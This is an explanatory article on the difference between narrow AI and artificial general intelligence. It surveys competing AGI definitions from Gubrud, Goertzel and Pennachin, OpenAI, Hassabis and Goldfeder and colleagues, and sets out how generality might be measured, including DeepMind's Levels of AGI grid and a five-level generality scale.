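# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence: how the difference is defined and how generality could be measured

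## What separates narrow AI from general AI?

Narrow AI performs well only on a limited set of tasks or a limited kind of input. Chess programs and systems that predict the shape of a protein are common examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A system that outperforms every human at one task is still narrow if its skill doesn't carry over to others. IEEE's reference page *Artificial general intelligence* describes generality as the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and to transfer knowledge from one setting to another without retraining for each task. It adds that there is no agreed test for whether a system has achieved this.

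### Tasks, domains and benchmarks

A task consists of a goal, the inputs a system receives, and a rule for judging its outputs. In French-to-English translation, for example, the input is a French sentence, the output is an English one, and the rule might be that a bilingual reader scores the result from 0 to 10. Changing any of these changes the task, so translating speech in a noisy café is a different task from translating clean text, even though the goal is the same. A domain is a group of related tasks. Translation is a domain that includes translating contracts, poems and subtitles. Chess and medical diagnosis are also domains. The boundaries between domains are partly conventional, which makes domains hard to count.

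A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A small one might contain 500 French sentences, each with an approved English translation. These are only a sample, and users want to know how well the system translates other sentences. Most modern systems learn from examples, called training data, and a system generalises when it does well on inputs that weren't in those examples. Suppose a program learns addition from pairs of two-digit numbers. If it correctly adds 47 and 38, a pair it wasn't trained on, it has generalised a little. Adding five-digit numbers would take more generalisation, and working out subtraction from what it has learned about addition would take more still.

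A benchmark can detect this only if the test items stayed out of the training data. If the five hundred sentences and their translations were already on the web when developers gathered the training data, a perfect score may reflect only memorization. IEEE lists this problem, called contamination, as a weakness of existing benchmarks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine's score on the SAT or the bar exam doesn't show whether it is regurgitating its training data or learning flexibly.

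### A chess machine and a person who learns

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of narrow AI. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by its builders, describes the design that made it narrow. The machine consisted of a 30-processor computer and 480 special-purpose chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million chess positions a second. The part of the chip that generated moves was an 8 × 8 array of logic circuits representing a chessboard. Another part scored each position by checking it for over 8,000 features, such as king safety, pawn structure or a rook on the seventh rank.

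Deep Blue did generalise to some extent, because it played strongly in chess positions that nobody had prepared it for. Chess has far too many positions to store a good move for each, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and a machine that only replayed its programmers' own ideas of good moves could not have played better than they did. But Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, which uses the same board, because the rules of chess were built into its hardware.

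Most of the learning behind Deep Blue's improvement was done by its engineers. An earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996 by 4 games to 2. Campbell and his colleagues spent most of the time before the rematch redesigning the scoring circuits, which went from about 6,400 features to about 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems that had shown up in the lost match and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The new version won by 3.5 to 2.5. A person who loses a chess match can go over the games that evening and play differently the next day. The same person can learn to cook from a relative and then spend three years studying law, without anyone redesigning them in between. They are general because one learner acquired all these skills, even though they may be mediocre at each.

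Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate the difference between narrow and general intelligence with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither learns the other's skill. A human who watches them can learn both. Humans can do this because of their ability to learn, not because they start with more built-in skills. People have walked on the Moon, for example, although none of their ancestors faced anything like a vacuum. Generality in this sense means being able to learn in domains that neither an engineer nor natural selection prepared the learner for.

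That is slightly different from the definition at the start, which was about the range of tasks a system can do. A thousand separate programs, with a switch to pick the right one, could cover many tasks but couldn't learn a new one. Some measures of generality assess range and others assess learning, and much of the disagreement about AGI comes from treating the two as the same.

AI researchers wanted breadth from early on. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver in 1957. *GPS*, a textbook chapter on the program, describes it as embodying the hope that a single program could solve any problem, given a suitable description. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) judged it a failure as a general solver because most problems can't be reduced to transforming one expression into another by fixed rules. He wrote that the problem of AI's lack of generality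 was "almost as unsolved as ever" fifteen years after his Turing Award lecture on the subject.

One of his examples shows that a program can be narrow even within its own subject. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was causing an illness, but it could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. Programs of its type could also do little with general statements. If given the rule that a sealed container is sterile once all the bacteria in it are dead, such a program could apply the rule only to particular bacteria, one at a time. A person who understands the rule and knows that heat kills bacteria can work out that heating a sealed can will sterilise it, but the program could not.

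### Minds and superhuman performance

People often use "weak" and "strong" as synonyms for narrow and general AI, which causes confusion because the terms come from a different argument. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, with understanding and other cognitive states. He did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room.

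Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. A human reader infers that he didn't eat it, and the program could make the same kind of inference for stories of this kind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside hand in questions, and he follows the rules and hands back symbols. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

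A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can insist that the memorised program forms a second system inside the man, with its own understanding. Searle thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove.

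The dispute does not affect the distinction between narrow and general AI, whoever is right. Searle assumes from the start that the room's outputs are perfect, and his objection applies to any formal program, including one that could also give legal advice and plan a dinner. A fully general system might therefore have no mind in his sense. The two ideas have been confused partly because the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", Searle's term for a program that has a mind, to mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The AI researcher Goertzel (2007), who believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from Kurzweil, preferred "artificial general intelligence" because it avoided Searle's meaning, according to Proulx's (2007) summary of one of Goertzel's papers.

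Breadth is also separate from how well a system performs its tasks. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. A system that could learn almost any office job, but did each one a bit worse than the average employee, would be subhuman yet far more general than Deep Blue. The term "human-level AI" tends to conflate breadth with skill, and it doesn't specify which humans are the baseline. Deep Blue, for example, only just beat Kasparov but would have easily beaten nearly everyone else.

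IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability across virtually all tasks, and distinguishes it from both AGI and strong AI. This definition doesn't settle Searle's question of whether such a system would have a mind.

### Degrees of generality

*Essentials of general intelligence* describes adaptivity, the ability to deal with changing and novel requirements, as a spectrum from rigid and domain-specific to flexible and general-purpose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it debatable whether even human intelligence is truly general, since humans are better at some cognitive tasks than at others. They claim only that human intelligence applies much more widely than that of other animals.

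Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further and told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in nature. Different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but the rapid change in their minds that makes this possible also makes them poor long-term planners. This seems a good argument against the idea of a mind that is best at everything, but a much weaker one against the idea that some minds are more general than others. A human can learn vastly more domains than a beaver can, whatever trade-offs each has.

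*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system that has it works in a qualitatively different way from everything before. This is largely a claim about what happens inside a system. Even if it's true, systems without general intelligence could differ a great deal in how many tasks they handle, and it would still be worth measuring by how much. The view also suggests that the range of tasks that systems can handle should jump at some point and not just rise gradually, and researchers can look for that jump.

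Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the two-way split worst. Their basic training has a single objective, predicting the next piece of a text, and by that measure they look as specialised as Deep Blue. But the text that people write contains almost every other task. To continue "The French word for cheese is", a model has to translate. To continue "17 × 6 =", it has to multiply or recall the answer, and to continue a half-written computer program, it has to do some programming. So a model that becomes good enough at prediction can also translate, write code, summarise reports and answer exam questions, without a separate design for each. If such a model is narrow AI, the term covers both Deep Blue, which can't play checkers, and a system that does hundreds of different jobs. But calling it AGI implies that it matches people on unfamiliar tasks, and a long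 list of abilities doesn't establish that.

IEEE reports a recurring argument that current systems are broad because their training corpora are enormous, and that they lack the kind of reasoning needed to handle genuinely novel problems. If the training text covers nearly everything, a system might need little generalisation to do nearly everything. Someone who needs a contract translated may not care, since the translation is just as useful whether or not the system generalised. A weakness in generalisation would show up on inputs far from anything in the training text, and those become harder to find as the text grows.

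Asking how well a system performs, and over what range of inputs, is more useful than classifying it as narrow or general. Output quality is how well an answer or action meets the standard for its task, such as the accuracy of a translation or the strength of a chess move. Breadth of input is the range of situations, formats and domains over which an evaluator judges that quality. Deep Blue's output quality was very high for chess positions, but it produced no output for any other input. A language model handles an enormous range of inputs, and its output quality varies across that range.

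A quality score means little without the range of inputs it covers. A translation system might get 95% of sentences right on clean printed French and 60% on handwritten recipes, and anyone who saw only the first number would think the system more general than it is. Testers can often use a narrow sample for people, because human abilities tend to go together. Somebody who passes the bar exam, for example, can almost certainly read a bus timetable. The same inference isn't justified for machines. According to Moravec's paradox (1988), tasks that are easy for humans tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, so a machine's high score on a difficult exam is weak evidence that it can do tasks any adult finds trivial. To make a claim about a wide range of inputs, testers have to sample that range.

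## What do the main definitions of AGI require?

The range a tester should sample depends on what AGI must be able to do, and the people who introduced the term wanted it for different purposes.

### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud asked what would happen if a country could automate both its factories and its armed forces. He thought that people limit the scale of industry and war more than materials or technology do, because they get tired, make mistakes and balk at senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain would remove that limit. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable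 in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The machine doesn't have to be conscious, resemble a brain or have any skill that its job doesn't require.

The term as people use it now has a separate origin. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told MIRI, an AI research institute, that he thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" and says he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring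 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates it to 2001. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) already listed the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so Legg can't have made the suggestion much later than Goertzel remembers.

The book came out in 2007 under Legg's title. In its preface, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Such systems can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new ones that they didn't know about when they were created. This description doesn't compare the system with people. The editors rejected the rival name "human-level intelligence" because humans are far better at some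 tasks than at others, and it is hard to say what their level would mean for a machine that works quite differently. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel are stricter about learning. They hold that a system must be able to learn to be capable of intelligence, and that it should build on its earlier experience. They also imagine an AGI with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own, which Gubrud did not require.

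OpenAI later adopted a definition closer to Gubrud's, because it also concerns replacing human work. The company's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention economic work and is much harder to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a TechCrunch report of December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI also had a financial definition. In 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* summed up Sam Altman's new principles as less about AGI and more about power.

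Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a definition that doesn't refer to economics. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote the remark from an article by Melanie Mitchell and reject it along with most of the other definitions.

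### Five points of difference

| | Which tasks? | Which humans? | What level? | Does physical work count? | Have the skill, or learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that needs a human mind | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Good enough to replace them | Yes, as far as it needs a brain | Both |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | A variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts | None | Not stated | Not stated | Both, with stress on learning |
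| OpenAI (charter) | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Better than humans | Not excluded | Have it |
| Hassabis | Pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Not stated | Able to do the task | Apparently not | Have it, though learning may itself be a task |

Gubrud's definition of AGI covers a narrower range of tasks than people now tend to assume, because it is limited to "industrial or military" ones. Burnell and colleagues leave out those words when they quote it, which makes the definition seem to cover all tasks.

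In OpenAI's version, the meaning of "most" depends on task weighting, the rule for how much each task counts. Suppose office workers do 45% of a country's paid hours and earn 60% of its wages, and a system outperforms them at all of their work but can't do physical work. The system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if tasks are weighted by wages, but not if they are weighted by paid hours. Neither measure counts unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

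Hassabis's word "cognitive" is meant to exclude physical work, but the two are hard to separate. Part of a plumber's job is working out where a leak comes from, and even walking over rubble takes a lot of judgement about where to step.

"Humans can do" is also ambiguous. If it means whatever some human can do, AGI must prove new theorems, compose symphonies and interpret between Finnish and Korean, a combination that probably no living person can manage. None of those tasks is required if it means whatever most humans can do. Burnell and colleagues propose a more exact baseline than any of the four definitions. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

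One of the profiles they discuss is a system above the sample's median on all ten faculties. This is a higher standard than average human ability. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (a half multiplied by itself ten times) would be above it on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but it is almost certainly well below half. The people who fall short presumably have general intelligence too.

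### "Human-level performance across unfamiliar domains"

This phrase is a fair summary of what most people seem to want from AGI, but it leaves a lot open, including what "human-level" means. People perform poorly in really unfamiliar domains and improve with practice. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess, for example, loses to any club player. The phrase therefore needs to include how long people have practised, because matching them after ten minutes with the rules is a different achievement from matching them after three years of study. The test conditions also matter, and Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

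"Performance" is ambiguous because a system may answer the same question differently on different attempts. A system that solves a problem on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so testers who report the average will describe it very differently from testers who report the best of five. "Across" also doesn't specify how many domains a system may fail in. A system that matches people in 95 domains out of 100 might be useless in the five that most jobs depend on.

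The word "unfamiliar" is ambiguous because a domain can be unfamiliar to the system, to its makers, or to people in general. A language model may have learned Hungarian inheritance law from its training text even though nobody at the company that built it knows any, so the domain is unfamiliar to the makers but not to the system. A card game that a tester made up last night is new to everyone, at least on the surface. Wang and Goertzel describe general intelligence as including the ability to generalise to "fundamentally new areas", but whether an area is new always depends on whose experience is considered. Pennachin and Goertzel make a similar point about unpredictability, noting that a creature that could live in ten dimensions might find our surroundings as predictable as we find chess.

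A test of generality has to use a domain that is unfamiliar to the system, and unfamiliarity is hard to establish when developers have trained the system on most published text. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can work out how to repair a machine that its training data didn't cover, and picks a knitting machine from the 1950s. There may be a scanned manual online, a forum thread about the same fault, or an Italian translation of the manual. Outsiders often can't search the training data, and even if they could, a search for the English wording would miss the Italian translation.

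To limit contamination, Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions and an independent audit. They worry about systems that have already seen solutions to the items or strategies for solving them. Keeping the questions private hides the solutions but does much less to hide the strategies. Even if a new set of bar exam questions is kept secret until the test, the training text probably contains thousands of worked answers to similar questions, from which a system could learn the strategies.

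Invented tasks go further in testing generalisation, although their parts are usually familiar. A card game invented last night probably has suits and turns. A tester can change a familiar task in steps and watch how quickly the quality of play falls. In chess, the tester might change how the knight moves, then the shape of the board, then the aim of the game. A system that plays ordinary chess well but plays badly once the knight moves differently was relying on familiarity. If its play holds up, the case for generalisation is stronger, but success on a strange task is harder to interpret than failure. People have been publishing chess variants for a long time, so the system may have seen similar ones before.

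### An office system that forgets overnight

A system could do most office work well and still remember nothing from one day to the next. It might draft contracts, reconcile accounts and write software better than a typical employee, and work for a whole day without supervision. If a manager explained on Monday that one client wants separate invoices for each site, the system would do this correctly all afternoon but would not remember the conversation on Tuesday.

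An AI system that can do office work has a decent claim to be AGI under OpenAI's charter, if office work makes up most economically valuable work. It is less clear whether the system would "outperform" humans, as the charter requires. It might do better than a new employee but worse than someone who has dealt with the same client for two years, and the charter doesn't specify which of them to compare it with.

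The system does worse by Hassabis's definition. Getting to know a job over several months is surely a cognitive task that humans can do, and this system can't do it. "Pretty much any" allows for an exception, but this one affects nearly every job. The system also fails by Gubrud's definition, because industry and war involve much more than office work, and whoever runs a mine has to keep learning about it.

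The system did learn to do something new on Monday, so it might meet the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, which doesn't specify how long the learning has to last. Their opening chapter rules it out, because it requires a system to become better at solving novel problems as it gains experience. Burnell and colleagues would probably rule it out too. Learning and memory are two of their ten faculties, and a system that scores below the human median on either has what they call significant cognitive weaknesses.

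Engineers could add a program that saves a summary every evening and feeds it back to the model the next morning. The program would be part of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. With a good enough program, the same model might pass a test it had failed. Burnell and colleagues think testers should judge the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

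The verdicts reverse for a system that starts out knowing almost nothing but can learn any trade in a month from an ordinary teacher. It fits Goertzel and Pennachin's description of learning very well, but under OpenAI's wording it isn't AGI on the day of its release, because it doesn't yet outperform anyone at anything. A single copy would take fifty years to learn 600 occupations. Six hundred copies, each learning a different one, would finish in a month, but it is unclear whether the charter's plural "systems" allows that. Gubrud saw copying as an advantage because the copies wouldn't need a 20-year education.

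### Are humans general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, think the word "general" in AGI is a mistake. People call human intelligence general either because an educated adult can do so many things, or because humans can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. Both reasons are circular, according to the paper, because each defines generality by what humans do and then holds humans up as the model of it. The main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, although it is no longer especially difficult to write a program that beats him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people are bad at chess but don't notice because they can't see their own blind spots.

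Hassabis answered this argument on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis thought it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He argued that the brain is general in a weaker sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

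Ability with unlimited time seems to be a poor guide to what anyone can do in practice. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded this in 2007. They called human intelligence "not all that general" and general only "in principle", since people have to fall back on slow methods such as mathematics for problems that evolution didn't prepare them for. For instance, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation.

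But the two editors didn't think this made "artificial general intelligence" a contradiction. Goertzel treats generality as a matter of degree, which was also the answer to Gopnik's objection. Ordinary language does the same when it calls a hospital "general" even though it doesn't treat animals.

This matters for the paper's table of faults. Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and their table lists seven entries with one fault for each. Four fail as inconsistent, because they call something general although it covers only human tasks or some other subset. Hassabis's definition is among these, and so is François Chollet's, which equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring skills. If "general" is a matter of degree, most of this group can be acquitted. OpenAI's definition fails because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing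 set of tasks, which is a more serious complaint. (The same sentence from OpenAI also appears among the inconsistent definitions, where the table wrongly credits it to Google DeepMind researchers.)

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the remaining two definitions as infeasible, because a system with finite resources can't be good at everything. If 1,000 units of computing are divided evenly among ten tasks, each gets 100, but if they are divided among a million, each gets a thousandth of a unit. This is a reasonable worry about Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments. It is much less convincing against Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which requires only a "wide range" of tasks. The calculation also leaves out the way learning one task can help with another. Someone who knows French, for example, needs less effort to learn Spanish. Goldfeder and colleagues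 accept this, but they point out that training on conflicting tasks can make a system worse at them.

Whether or not humans are general, they are a useful if imperfect standard because they are the only known example of something that can do most of the jobs in a modern economy. Burnell and colleagues treat human capabilities as "a key reference point", but they expect machines to have some cognitive processes that humans lack and allow that parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that human performance can help in early development, but they worry that a field with humans as its goal will overlook valuable tasks that no human can do. A test made up only of human tasks would not measure those tasks.

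Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. It doesn't have to be good at all of them at once, and they expect a system that specializes in protein folding to beat one that also folds laundry. The office system that forgets overnight clearly fails this definition, while the quick apprentice is the right kind of system but would have to end up better than people at each trade. A system that could learn to exceed humans at any human task would still be extremely general by most people's standards, and the first half of the definition still uses humans as the baseline.

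The proposed measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new skills. For a single task, this looks easier to assess than an endless checklist, but with several tasks the weighting problem returns. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in 2 hours and welding in 50, while system B takes 10 hours to learn each. With equal weights, A averages 26 hours and B averages 10, so B is more adaptable. If bookkeeping gets 90% of the weight, A's average drops to 6.8 hours while B's stays at 10, so A is more adaptable.

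Testers would also have to choose a unit for learning speed. A system that plays a million simulated games in an hour learns in less time than a person but needs far more games. Prior knowledge can also distort the measurement, since a system will appear to learn bookkeeping almost instantly if its training text contained a lot of it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks have utility, and describe the choice as largely separate from their arguments. But the measurement depends on that choice, because it determines whether A or B wins.

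## How does a grid of performance and generality classify AI systems?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a grid in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". A system's row shows how well it performs, and its column shows whether it is narrow or general. A definition such as OpenAI's instead draws a single line between AGI and everything else. The group arrived at the grid by comparing nine existing definitions and tests, including the Turing test, Searle's strong AI and OpenAI's charter.

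### Six principles and six levels

"Levels of AGI" compares earlier definitions of AGI and draws six principles for a good one. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system needs neither consciousness nor a brain-like design. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify by showing that it can do the tasks, even if legal or ethical obstacles prevent its use. The tasks should be ones people value in real life, even when these are harder to score than a multiple-choice test. Finally, the definition should mark out stages on the way to AGI, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

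| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None |
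| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The narrow column covers systems with a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, is general but not AI because people do the work. From level 1 upwards, every cell in the general column has "AGI" in its name except the top one, which is called artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso".

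Above level 1, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, not with all adults. For example, a system that translates Finnish into Korean is Competent if it matches the median adult who knows both languages.

Morris and colleagues match earlier definitions of AGI to different rows of the grid. They match Emerging AGI to the definition used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. So two people can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they set the threshold for AGI at different rows.

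### Classifying AlphaFold and ChatGPT

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Because this is a single task, AlphaFold belongs in the narrow column. Morris and colleagues judge that it outperforms the best scientists who work on protein structure, which makes it a Superhuman Narrow AI. Its inability to do anything else does not affect its row.

In September 2023, ChatGPT could attempt tasks in many domains, so it belongs in the general column. The paper rates the leading language models of the time as Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. A general system's row is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was an Emerging AGI. The best language models also appear in the Competent row of the narrow column, for the few tasks they did well. A model can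 occupy two cells because its classification depends on whether an evaluator considers one task or all of them.

Morris and colleagues admit that some of the placements are loose. Deep Blue is a row below AlphaFold even though it beat Kasparov, perhaps because the match was so close. DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is rated Expert partly because its images are better than most people could draw. The paper's own rule requires a comparison with people who can draw, which is a much harder test. Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 may only be Competent in practice, because most users don't know how to phrase requests that get its best results.

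A bigger uncertainty is what "most tasks" means. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system's percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 96, 92, 80, 71, 63, 55, 40, 30 and 20. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven of them, so if "most" means more than half, it is a Competent AGI. If "most" means nine out of ten, it drops to Emerging, because its ninth-best score is only at the 30th percentile. Morris and colleagues decline to name the right share, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100% because people don't perform consistently across all tasks either.

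Morris and colleagues also decline to name the tasks, and *AGI Defined*, a short summary of the paper, objects that it has neither a list of tasks nor a method for choosing them. They suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. Testers could then at least show that a system has not reached a level, because failing even one ordinary task that people can typically do is evidence that it hasn't.

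### Autonomy as a separate scale

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 to 5, because how independently a system works is separate from how capable it is. At level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a pile of documents. At level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms, at level 4 an expert that leads while people give feedback, and at level 5 an agent that works alone.

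Morris and colleagues describe higher capability as "unlocking" more autonomy without requiring it. They think Emerging AGI could probably act as a consultant and possibly as a collaborator, but that full autonomy probably needs Exceptional AGI or ASI. A hospital, for example, could decide that a system able to work alone should only answer doctors' questions.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reports a stronger claim by Feng and colleagues that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability, so capability benchmarks can't measure autonomy. This seems right about how much freedom a system has, but whether it should have that freedom still depends on what it can do reliably.

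### Placements after 2023

The placements in the table date from September 2023, and developers have since replaced its language models with newer ones. Later accounts were slow to raise the ratings. METR describes ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI in this framework, below the median skilled human in most domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, say that systems from around 2024 reach only that level.

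Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses a different scale. It tentatively places OpenAI's o3 model, with suitable tools, at the partial AGI stage "at least for mathematics, programming, and some hard sciences". This is closer to a high rating in a few domains than to a general one.

The most recent statement by members of the framework's original group is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Legg and Allan Dafoe. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and says that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". It names no model and reports no test for this, so the claim is an informed opinion and not a measurement. Others claim that some systems of 2026 are already AGI. Genewein and colleagues dispute the breadth of those systems rather than their performance, since the same paper mentions an AI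 run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch.

They also describe AGI as roughly the level of the median human, while the original Competent level requires the performance of the median skilled adult. Most adults can't read a chest X-ray at all, so a system could beat the median human at it and still be far worse than an ordinary radiologist.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, reinterpret each level as a minimum that a system's stronger abilities exceed. They use "jaggedness" to mean a profile of strengths and weaknesses very different from the human one. They illustrate it with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). On the mathematics test, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and one of the models, Gemini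 2.5 Pro, scored 13.2, 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the same model scored 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the average.

If human scores follow a bell curve, those results are at about the 98th and 15th percentiles. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, or about the 99th and 68th. The floor rose mostly because of the puzzles, where the model went from well below the human median to above it. If these two tasks were the whole test, the model would have risen from below Competent to Competent. Two tasks are too few to support a placement, and the paper includes them only to show the method.

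By the same numbers, a perfect score on the puzzles would be only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average, or about the 94th percentile on a bell curve. The test therefore could not show that any system was Exceptional. Telling the top three rows apart requires tasks hard enough to separate the best people from one another.

### Two columns or five levels of generality?

The grid has five levels of performance above zero but only two values for generality, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which does one task, and Siri, which answers questions and sets timers, are both classed as narrow. If a developer extended a narrow system from one task to fifty related ones, it might stay in the narrow column even though users would notice the difference. Similarly, a general system that does ordinary work in ten domains could share a cell with one that does it in a thousand.

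The paper defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This definition is better than the paper's table because a range can be any size. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the framework a valuable starting point but hold that generality comes in degrees. They divide it into five levels above G.0, the level for a system that can't do a task in any domain.

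| Level | What the system can do | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo |
| G.3 | Succeed in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None |

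This scale separates AlphaGo from Waymo, which the two-column grid would put together. Driving involves navigation, avoiding obstacles and following traffic rules, which are much more varied than playing Go. The scale depends on how varied a system's mastered tasks are as well as how many there are. A program that learned forty board games would still be at G.2, since board games share a structure and a type of objective.

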